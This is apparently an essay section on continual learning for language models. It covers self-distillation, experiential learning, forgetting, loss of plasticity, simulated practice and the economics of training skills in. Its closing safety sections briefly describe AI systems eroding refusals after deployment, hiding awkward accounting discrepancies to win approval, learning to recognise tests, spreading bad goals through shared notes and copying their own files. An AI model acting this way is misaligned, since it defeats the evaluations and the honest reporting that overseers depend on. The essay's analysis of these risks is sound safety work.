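Engineers call the intermediate results that a model stores for every token it reads the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it contains. Patel compares its size with the space that a model's weights devote to each token of training text. His example is Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

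80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes per token

In training, about 15 trillion tokens went into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Since 320 kilobytes is about 2.6 million bits, the cache takes up roughly 35 million times as much space per token as the weights do.

That is a good reason not to keep every user's sessions in one ever-growing context. It matters less for one company's notes, because the model can recompute the cache from the text, which takes little storage. A Llama 3 token averages just under four characters of English, so a million tokens of notes fit in about 4 megabytes on a disk. The main difficulty is holding them all in fast memory while the model works. An agent can avoid most of that memory use by loading only the notes it needs, but it may never look up the right one.

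Newer designs also store context in much less memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports a cache about 2% the size of a common baseline's for a million-token context. Llama 3 70B stores its cache in the same format as that baseline, so an equal saving would cut its 320 kilobytes per token to about 6.4 and Patel's ratio to about 700,000. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a still smaller cache in a model that roughly matches the larger V4-Pro overall. The model scored lower than V4-Pro on LongBench-V2, a test of long-context ability (45.2 against 51.5), but the smaller cache may not be the cause, because V4.1-Flash also uses far fewer weights at a time.

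Other researchers shrink a cache after the model has built it. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cache with a much smaller one that gives nearly the same results when the model refers back to it. On some datasets, the new cache was 50 times smaller with little loss of quality. *ARC-KV* (Li, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) speeds up a slow version of this method. On a reading test, it cut compaction time from 960 seconds to 37. With 10% of the cache kept, the model answered 64.7% of questions correctly, against 64.1% with the older method.

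If an agent's memory used to fill up in a week, a fiftyfold saving would make it last about a year, by which time the company might have a newer model anyway. Patel's arithmetic is therefore a stronger argument against one context for everybody than against a long context for one job. Patel himself suspects that researchers lack the right loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and he doesn't consider the design of the network the main obstacle.

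### The model as its own teacher

The candidate Patel describes is on-policy self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Here both are the same model, but only the teacher can see what happened in the session. For the accounts model, the procedure would be:

1. The harness saves the March session, or notes drawn from it, as a text c.
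2. The trainer gives the student a task x, such as preparing the April freight entry, without c. The student writes an answer y.
3. The teacher receives x and c and reads the student's answer. At each token, it works out how probable it finds every possible next token.
4. The trainer adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
5. After many tasks, the student should answer without c much as the teacher answers with it.

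"On-policy" means that the student trains on answers it wrote itself. In the version that most concerns learning from sessions, the loss is

L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) ) ]

where pₜ(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v at position t, qₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for the same token, and |y| is the length of the answer. E averages over tasks and over the answers that the student writes. The inner sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when student and teacher agree completely.

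Suppose the April bill is missing and the student writes a two-token answer, "Enter nothing". To keep the arithmetic short, assume only two tokens are possible at each position.

| Position | Token | Student, p | Teacher, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Post | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | estimate | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two positions contribute

0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04

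0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36

and the loss is their average, 0.70. Nearly all of it comes from the token where the haulier's habit matters. If training moves the student to even odds between "nothing" and "estimate", the loss falls to 0.27.

Reinforcement learning would give the whole answer one score. In the earlier example of three passes in eight attempts, every token in a failed attempt had the same advantage of −0.375, including a harmless word like "Enter". Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that self-distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each token:

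rₜ = ln( qₜ(yₜ) / pₜ(yₜ) )

"Enter" gets −0.12 and "nothing" gets −2.08, whereas "estimate" would have gotten +1.50. The trainer needs no grader and only one attempt per task. But the teacher's judgment depends entirely on the model and its notes, unlike a grader's score, which comes from outside the model.

A simpler idea is to train the model to predict the text of the session. Patel objects that nobody gets better at a job by memorising a transcript of each day. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a comparable test with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which their 7-billion-weight model had not been trained on. After training on the text of the articles, the model answered only 9% of questions fully correctly. Training it to imitate written answers raised this to 80%, and self-distillation raised it to 89%, close to the 91% it achieved with the right article in its context.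 On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the three methods scored 7%, 80% and 98%. The comparison slightly favours the last two methods, because they also trained the model on questions about the articles.

Self-distillation can't store a lesson that the model fails to pick up in context. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary imitation, while one with 7 billion did 4 points better and one with 14 billion did 7 points better. Larger models should therefore benefit more. But if a model can't work out Patel's taste in video editing by reading six months of edits, self-distillation can't train that taste into its weights.

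### Online Experiential Learning

Shenfeld's team used expert demonstrations, which a working agent seldom gets. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, Microsoft Research, March 2026) trained models on their own experience, without a reward.

The method has two stages. In the extraction stage, the model plays a series of games and, after each, writes down what it thinks the rules and good strategies are. It repeats this ten times with different random choices, producing ten sets of notes. In the consolidation stage, the trainer takes records of further games and cuts each one off at every point where the model had to move. The model being trained, called the student, answers from that point without notes, while a frozen copy with one set of notes acts as its teacher. The updated model then plays new games, and the cycle repeats. One round of training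 used 1,280 or 6,400 game records.

The team tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on two small puzzles. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3 × 3 grid without falling into either of two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target on a 6 × 6 grid. The team removed the rules from the instructions, so the models had to work them out. The table shows the percentage of games the models won before training, with notes in context, and after consolidation, when they played without notes.

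| Model and game | Source of lessons | Before | In context | Consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | its own notes | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Qwen3-4B's notes | 7.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban | its own notes | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban | raw game records | 7.5 | 10.9 | 7.8 |

The first round added 13.9 points on Sokoban. The team charts further gains in later rounds but gives no figures for them. By the third round, it reports, Qwen3-1.7B's answers on Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. The consolidated models beat the same models with notes in context, which Dong and colleagues attribute to practice on positions that the notes' author had never encountered.

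They also found that adding more notes stopped helping past a certain point, which fits Patel's view that context alone is not enough. But they limited the notes to between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, so this doesn't show what a large model could do with a million tokens. They found that a small model learns best from its own notes, but in the banking experiment Mistral Large did better with a stronger model's notes. The banking notes came from corrections, while the small model's notes were guesses.

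Frozen Lake is an easy test of whether a lesson carries over. If the start and goal stay in opposite corners, as in the game's standard rules, there are only 21 ways to place two holes on the other seven squares. The 128 test maps must therefore include many repeats, and the model had probably seen most of them in training. Sokoban has far more possible boards, and the model won about one game in five there after the first round.

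The researchers did not test the method on office work, real users, large models or sessions longer than five turns. Each model learned a single game, so none had to keep one skill while learning another. The researchers checked for forgetting with one test of instruction-following. The model's score stayed close to its original level with this method, but fell when the model trained on the teacher's answers instead of the student's.

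### How much the model forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to train one model to answer science questions, then to call software tools, then to reason about medical cases. The model kept its earlier skills at each step, while a model trained by ordinary imitation lost them. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computing as imitation.

Later experiments are less encouraging. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, using either reinforcement learning or a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's work. After the mathematics stage, the self-distilled model scored 56.4% on hard contest problems, compared with 44.7% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. After all four stages, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen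 to 34.4%, barely above its initial 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. The model trained with reinforcement learning finished above its starting level in every area.

The table of probabilities above helps explain why. The teacher gives "Post" a slightly higher probability than "Enter", although both are correct, so self-distillation nudges the student towards "Post" too. Reinforcement learning doesn't favor either word if both lead to passing answers. Over thousands of tokens, such nudges add up, and Wang and colleagues found that self-distillation changed the weights more than reinforcement learning did. Patel writes in his essay that self-distillation makes the same small, targeted updates as reinforcement learning, but this evidence contradicts him.

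In *OPDArena* (October 2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues compared the methods on base models that had not been through post-training. They trained each model once, on 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on mathematics and seven unrelated sets of questions. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | imitation | +9.8 | −4.5 |
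| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | self-distillation | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | imitation | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | reinforcement learning | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | self-distillation | −3.0 | −0.1 |

Self-distillation caused little forgetting here but also produced no learning. This may be because base models are poor at using a worked solution in their context, so the teacher would have little to pass on. If so, the result may not apply to finished products.

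Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, help reconcile these findings. In 1,200 training runs on two finished models, they varied, among other things, how quickly the teacher's weights followed the student's. On every task, the model learned more as the teacher followed faster, up to a point, and then less. That point differed between tasks, so two teams using the same setting on different tasks could easily reach opposite conclusions. The models learned most tasks best by imitation, but self-distillation usually preserved more of their other abilities for the same amount learned.

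Averaging the trained weights with the originals restored much of what Wang and colleagues' model had lost after mathematics training. A version of this method that kept only the largest changes raised the model's score on logic puzzles from 74.5% to 79.4%, compared with 81.6% before training, but lowered its score on contest mathematics from 56.4% to 50.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that the damage was greatest in subjects fairly close to the one being trained, and smaller in distant ones. If that holds for office work, training a model on one client's freight could harm its work on another client's freight more than its work on tax law.

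### Uncorrected errors, wrong lessons and private data

When the student makes a mistake early in an answer, the rest of the answer builds on it. Patel points out that the teacher is then commenting on text it would never have written, so its later corrections are of little use. He suggests having the teacher rewrite the answer from the error onwards.

Zuin and colleagues' results support this kind of change for lessons that conflict with a model's habits. They trained models on arithmetic in base nine and on maps with the compass rotated by 90 degrees. The student models learned much more from answers written by the teacher than from their own, with almost no extra forgetting. The difference was smaller on ordinary tasks. A company that does its accounts in an unusual way might therefore need to train its model on the teacher's answers.

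Some errors produce no correction. If the teacher still enters zero for freight after reading the notes, it agrees with the student, so the divergence is zero and the weights don't change. Only a person or an outside check can catch such an error.

A wrong lesson is worse than a missed one, because the teacher passes it on. In Dong and colleagues' method, nobody checks the notes that the model writes. Their model wrote that the player wins Sokoban by reaching the target square and should avoid the boxes, when in fact the player has to push the box there. The researchers had replaced the rules with a general request to reach the goal, which may have misled the model. The model still improved, perhaps because its other advice, such as checking for walls before each move, was sound.

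*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) notes that a larger gap between teacher and student doesn't necessarily make for a more useful update. If the controller wrongly tells the model that the haulier has gone out of business, the teacher's predictions will differ sharply from the student's, and training will push the student hard in the wrong direction. Removing that lesson from the weights means restoring an older version or training again, whereas somebody can delete a mistaken note in a second. In Patel's sketch, a user's thumbs up decides whether the model absorbs a week's work, which would filter out some bad weeks but could let through a bad lesson from a good one.

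The student can also pick up the teacher's verbal habits. Shenfeld and colleagues' student models sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. The team fixed this by ignoring the first few tokens in training. Wang and colleagues found that such habits can grow when the teacher is regularly updated from the student, because each copies the other's quirks.

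Privacy is another problem. Dong and colleagues' server never needs access to the user's systems, but it does need records of the user's sessions, first to extract notes and then as starting points for practice. An accounts department's records would contain ledger entries and the controller's messages. A company could run both stages on a private copy of the model, but it would then lose the shared model Patel hopes for, which learns from everybody's work.

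### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A model that updates its weights every week for years may become worse at learning new things, as well as forgetting old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that this gradually happens to ordinary neural networks. The researchers trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did only about as well as a simple linear model.

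The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with a standard algorithm that laboratories have also used on language models. Its performance rose for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. Most of the network's units, the small components that combine signals using the weights, had become inactive.

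The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, works like the standard method for calculating weight changes, but at each step it also resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values so that they can learn something new. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn for as long as the team tested them. A penalty on large weights is easier to add and also helped in many cases.

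In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton claims that the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The 2024 experiments don't establish that. In one, the team kept training on old image classes to measure the loss of learning ability separately from forgetting. The team also did not try the method on large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. The algorithm could even harm rare knowledge. If the units that store the haulier's habit are active only once a month, it might count them as little used and reset them.

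Wang and colleagues' model learned only four subjects in a row, probably too few for this loss to show. The loss would matter more after hundreds of Patel's weekly updates.

### Practising in self-made simulations

Self-distillation extracts as much as it can from a single session. Patel's other proposal, which he calls dreaming and considers much more speculative, is to create more experience. After a session, the model would write RL environments that imitate the user's workplace, practise in them and update its weights. A model that does a company's accounts might build fifty versions of the month-end close, each with different missing bills, and train on them overnight. This practice would require computing instead of months of real closes.

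Patel's precedent is EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that after two hours of play per game, it reached a mean of 1.9 times the human score and a median of 1.16 times. An earlier system, DQN, reached a similar mean but needed 500 times as much play. EfficientZero needs less because it learns to predict how the game will respond and, as Patel describes it, plays dozens of imagined games for each real step. He says it would probably beat a novice who had also played for two hours, but it beat the human score in only 14 of the 26 games.

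An Atari game also shows its score on screen and responds the same way to everyone. A workplace simulation would need a program that behaves like the accounting software, which coding agents can increasingly write, and a grader that correctly scores how well the books were closed. If the model wrote a faulty grader, it would train itself to satisfy that grader. In the start-up Engram's work with Harvey, a model trained on exercises it had generated from a fictional firm's files. That is a modest step in this direction, but the model worked from existing documents and did not have to simulate how people would react.

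Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", and their objection also applies to dreaming. It is partly right for the accounts model. A simulated close can include the late freight bill only if somebody has already told the model about it. Overnight practice could make the model quicker and more reliable at handling that case, but if the haulier changed its terms, the model would have to wait for the next real bill to find out.

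## Which skills are worth training in

Even if researchers solve the problems of forgetting and wrong lessons, so that a model can learn both Excel and the haulier's habits at work, learning at work would still have drawbacks. An AI laboratory would therefore still have to decide which skills to train in before release.

Let F be the one-off cost of training a skill in, which covers the simulated software, the exercises and the computing. Let c be the cost of learning the same skill at one customer, which covers computing, the time people spend supervising the model and the damage from its mistakes. If N customers need the skill and the model has to learn it separately at each, training it in is cheaper when

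F < N × c

Dividing both sides by c gives the break-even number of customers, F / c. The table works through two examples with invented figures. The first is a tool that many offices use, with F set to roughly the cost of a copy of an ordinary website, 100 exercises and five training runs at the prices quoted earlier. The second is one biology lab's way of preparing its slides, from Patel's story about macrophages.

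| | Common tool | One lab's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training in, F | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of learning at one customer, c | $300 | $2,000 |
| Customers, N | 5,000 | 1 |
| Total cost of learning at work, N × c | $1,500,000 | $2,000 |
| Break-even number of customers, F / c | about 1,333 | 25 |

Training in wins for the tool and learning at work wins for the slides. Patel reaches the same verdict on both kinds of skill.

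The formula also limits what an outsider can infer from a purchase. If cost is its only motive, a laboratory that trains in the common tool must expect c to exceed F / N, or $80 per customer. It could still be confident that models will learn well at work but expect each customer to spend more than $80 on corrections. With a million customers the threshold would be 40 cents, so a laboratory with almost any opinion about on-the-job learning might buy practice in Excel or a browser. Paying $50,000 to train in one biology lab's slides would be much stronger evidence of doubt about on-the-job learning, because a laboratory would do that only if it expected learning on site to fail or to cost more than $50,000. Patel gives no example of an AI laboratory doing this.

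Training one skill into a model can also make others cheaper to learn. If practice with the common tool later saves $50 on each of 10,000 small local skills, the total saving of $500,000 covers F by itself. This example illustrates Patel's later view of what practice is for.

The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) make a similar assumption about people in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, advice about a particular case helps only someone with the general knowledge to interpret it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls this one of the model's more contestable premises. The assumption seems safe for the accounts model, though, because a note about estimating freight is useless to a model that hasn't learned what an accrual is.

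### When copies can share a lesson

An accountant who has learned a tool can't copy the skill to a colleague. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that copying an AI model's weights passes on its skills without anyone having to explain them. If every customer's model receives what the first one learned, the cost of learning the common tool at work falls from $1.5 million to $300, far less than the cost of training it in. Learning at work would still be cheaper if a shared lesson cost 1,000 times as much to teach, which is possible given how much data Cursor needs for each update.

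Sharing doesn't have to be complete. If each model gets a share s of the skill from the others and learns the rest itself, the total cost is about

N × c × (1 − s)

and training in loses once s passes about 73%.

Patel's inference is strongest for common tools. A laboratory that expected cheap learning and nearly complete sharing very soon would save nothing by buying exercises for such a tool, so one that buys them to save money must doubt either the learning or the sharing. Patel's inference requires doubt about learning, but the laboratory could easily doubt the sharing instead, because many customers will not allow it.

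Refusals hardly matter for a common tool, since one willing customer can teach the model for everybody. That customer bears the whole cost while its competitors benefit equally, but the laboratory could pay the $300 itself. Refusals matter more for skills that can be learned only from confidential work, such as negotiating an acquisition. Chatterji and colleagues note that the risk of losing intellectual property has always limited what firms will contract out to each other. A laboratory that expects such refusals has to hire lawyers to write exercises, even if its models learn well on the job.

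### When the skill earns money at once

The comparison so far leaves out time. Suppose the common tool brings in an extra $100,000 a month once the model can use it. The training, which costs $400,000, then pays for itself in four months. Even if, after two years, models could learn the tool on the job and share what they learned with every copy at no cost, the laboratory would already have collected $2.4 million, $2 million more than it spent on training, not counting the cost of running the model.

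If R is the extra revenue per month and T is the number of months until learning at work makes the training redundant, the purchase pays when

R × T > F

so a laboratory that buys the training must expect T to be longer than F / R. Here that is four months. Amodei's forecast of a year or two for continual learning passes this test, and so does Patel's forecast of five to ten years for human-level learning. An observer who sees the purchase cannot tell which of the two the laboratory believes, and the conclusion holds whether or not copies can share lessons.

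The repayment time depends heavily on R, however, which should include only revenue that the laboratory would not otherwise have earned. If most customers would have subscribed anyway, the skill might add just $10,000 a month. Repayment would then take 40 months, and a laboratory that expected models to learn on the job within two years would lose $160,000 on the purchase. Spending on skills that pay back slowly would therefore support Patel's argument. Laboratories don't publish revenue by skill, so outsiders can't tell which purchases pay back slowly.

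### General and firm-specific skills

The formula adds up everyone's costs without showing who pays them. The economist Gary Becker worked out who pays for training human workers. His *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) distinguishes general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which helps mainly at the firm that provides it. For example, a hospital gives a young doctor general training, while an employer gives a new recruit specific training by showing them how its own organisation works.

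In a competitive labour market, Becker argues, firms won't pay for general training. A trained worker could earn more elsewhere, so her employer has to raise her wage by as much as her output rises and gains nothing. She pays for the training herself by accepting lower wages while she learns. Specific training doesn't raise the wage she could get elsewhere, so the firm can profit from it, but loses its investment if she leaves. She would lose hers if she had paid and the firm dismissed her. Becker therefore expects the two to share both the cost and the return. In his equation, the wage during training is

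W = MP − (1 − a) C

where MP is what the worker could produce if she were not training, C is the full cost of the training, including lost output, and a is the share of the later return that the firm keeps. Take a worker who could produce $5,000 a month and training that costs $1,000. If it is completely general, a is 0 and she earns $4,000. If it is specific and the firm keeps 60% of the return, she earns $4,600.

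An AI laboratory owns its model's general skills, such as using Excel, and can rent them to every customer at once. In Becker's theory, trainees pay for general training because they collect the return in higher wages. The laboratory collects the return on general skills in the same way, through the price it charges. The theory therefore predicts that laboratories will pay to train models in common tools, and that customers will pay, at least in part, for skills that only they can use. The market broadly fits this prediction: laboratories buy copies of office software for training, and a few companies hire start-ups to train a model on their own tasks. The prediction doesn't depend on how well anyone expects models to learn at work.

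A customer and a vendor should divide the cost of a specific skill according to where the model stores it. Notes can move to another vendor's model, as they did between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, so the customer keeps what it pays for. If the skill is in a private copy of the weights, the customer loses it by switching vendors, and the vendor loses a client. Each has a reason to make the other share the cost, like Becker's worker and firm. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) models a related case, in which the producer of a general model and a specialist in some field first agree on a deal and then each invest in the model's performance.

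Becker's theory describes real labour markets imperfectly. In a paper published by the US Department of Labor, Loewenstein and Spletzer report survey data showing that employers often pay for training that looks general. Labour markets may be less competitive than Becker assumed. *Training and Innovation in Italian Manufacturing Firms* (2026) summarises work by Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who showed that firms can gain from general training when wages are compressed or rivals can't tell how good a worker is.

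The same paper describes Edward Lazear's idea that a firm may need an unusual mixture of skills that are each common elsewhere. A biology lab's method might combine a standard stain, a standard microscope and an odd way of cutting the tissue. An AI lab could train in the common parts for thousands of customers and leave only the cutting for the model to learn on site. N should be counted separately for each part of a job, because the whole job can have an N of 1 even when most of its parts do not.

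### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Patel's examples of local skills mix two properties that can occur separately. Some knowledge is useful at only one firm, and some is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully explain it. Chatterji and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on tacit knowledge: "we know more than we can tell".

| | Easy to write down | Hard to put into words |
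|---|---|---|
| Useful at many firms | how to build a pivot table | a sense that a profit margin looks wrong |
| Useful at one firm | the haulier bills two weeks late | what Patel likes in a video edit |

A skill is worth training in when many firms share it and a grader can recognise a good result, even if no one can put the skill into words. For example, a laboratory could plant errors in simulated accounts and reward the model for finding them, even if no accountant had ever explained how she spots them. For the haulier, notes are more suitable than training. The editor's skill is hard to provide either way, because only one customer would pay to train it in and no one can write it down.

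*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people acquire tacit knowledge only by doing the work, often beside someone more experienced. It cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of engineers at a large American firm, in which other employers were more likely to hire away those who had worked near their colleagues. Some of what these engineers learned was evidently useful elsewhere. An editor who works with Patel for six months probably also learns a good deal about editing interviews in general, and a laboratory could train that general skill into a model.

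Economists disagree about whether AI will make knowledge gained at work more or less valuable. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), AI adds to the knowledge that people get from schooling:

Z = E + M(A)

E is the worker's own textbook knowledge, and M(A) is what AI of capability A supplies. Production combines Z with knowledge gained through practice. If neither can easily replace the other, more AI raises the share of output that comes from practice. In this model, every skill a laboratory trains into AI makes learning at work more valuable. The model assumes that AI supplies only knowledge people can write down.

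Chatterji and colleagues reject that assumption, because machine learning uses examples to find patterns that nobody has put into rules. They call the result machine-tacit knowledge. But they too suggest that workers' firm-specific expertise might become particularly valuable as general AI takes over more tasks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect powerful AI to write down local knowledge that used to be inseparable from the people who held it. A head office could then use that knowledge without leaving decisions to local staff, as Goldfarb summarises their argument in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. If they are right, c will fall for many skills that now look impossible to teach. These theories are about AI more capable than today's, so they can't show how soon that will happen.

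The available data cover firms where people do much of the learning. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measure a firm's investment in AI by the AI-skilled people it employs. They find that higher investment is associated with faster productivity growth in recent years, though not in the previous decade, and attribute the gains to lasting firm-specific knowledge from learning by doing. This suggests that companies already pay a large part of c in the salaries of staff who adapt AI to the business.

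Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, estimate what faster learning could be worth. They ask how much US output would rise if young businesses were as productive as mature ones from the start and entrepreneurs could tell in advance which ideas would last. In their model, output is multiplied by

(y × ℓ)^(1 − ν)

Here y is the ratio of mature establishments' size to the average, ℓ is the same ratio for how long they survive, and ν measures how slowly returns diminish as a firm grows. With y about 3, ℓ about 7 and ν at 0.75, output would rise by a factor of 21^0.25, or about 2. That estimate counts only establishments more than 46 years old as mature. With a threshold of five years, the gain is 22%. About three quarters of the doubling comes from firms surviving longer. The calculation also assumes that some technology speeds up learning, and is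 not evidence that AI can. Even so, it gives laboratories a reason to pursue learning on the job while they sell trained-in skills.

### Reliability and testing

An average cost per customer doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. If a model learning the common tool at work has a 2% chance of making a $100,000 mistake, such as paying a supplier twice, the expected loss is $2,000. That raises c from $300 to $2,300 and cuts the break-even number of customers from 1,333 to 174. A cautious customer might refuse the risk at any price.

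A model trained in a skill still makes mistakes, but the lab can find many of them in a simulator. Patel told Amodei that employers put up with new staff who are of little use for the first few months because they become valuable later. Software buyers may be less patient.

The cost of testing is another reason to train skills in. If each of 5,000 customers had a private copy that changed every month, a $1,000 safety check after each change would cost $60 million a year in total. A single shared model that kept learning would be far cheaper to test. Cursor already tests each update of Composer, but a general model can go wrong in many more ways than a coding agent.

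### The safety case for fixed weights

Laboratories and government institutes test models before release on the assumption that users will get the same model that passed. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), learning in the weights after release would undermine that assumption even if nobody attacked the system. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to help write malware. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in when people object, and the original test result no longer describes it. This can happen because the new learning changes the same weights that store its training to refuse.

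Ordinary jobs can teach models bad habits too. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people becoming less honest about their time when employers reward billable hours. An accounting model that gets approval for closing the books quickly might learn to stop reporting awkward discrepancies. Before release, a laboratory can choose training exercises that don't reward this, but it has much less control over what a customer rewards.

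The Oxford group suggests several precautions, such as logging every update and retesting a model once it has changed by a set amount from the version that passed. It admits that nobody has fully developed them. Constant testing also creates a problem, because a model that learns from everything may learn to recognise tests.

Fixing a model's weights removes only part of the danger. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, points out that a model's behaviour also changes with what is in its context window and its stored notes. Safety training already weakens in some long conversations. The paper proposes putting systems through long simulated histories before release to see how their behaviour might change, and then monitoring how each one is changing.

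Notes are still easier to control than weights, because a person or a program can read and filter them. The post on safety and alignment therefore argues for learning that stays in text and can't take a model far from the version that passed its tests. It also warns that notes shared between copies could spread bad goals, and that an agent could copy its own files elsewhere more easily than it could steal its weights.

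Amodei has suggested that companies could perhaps make AI systems safe "by not having them do continual learning". He said this in an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, which the blog post *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) dates to 12 February. He said fixed weights have made safety easier because every copy is in effect the same person. Learning on the job would bring many new problems, he said, and he doubted that it was strictly necessary. He connected the idea to international treaties that would rule out some lines of development. He remained sceptical that such treaties would work, but thought one of this kind "doesn't seem dead on arrival".

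A lab that adopted that policy would have to train in every general skill it wanted to sell, even if it were certain that its models could learn them on the job. Its spending would then reflect a decision about safety, and outsiders couldn't use it to infer what the lab expected its models to learn at work. Such a policy probably explains little of Anthropic's current spending, since Amodei told Patel in the same month that the company was working on continual learning.
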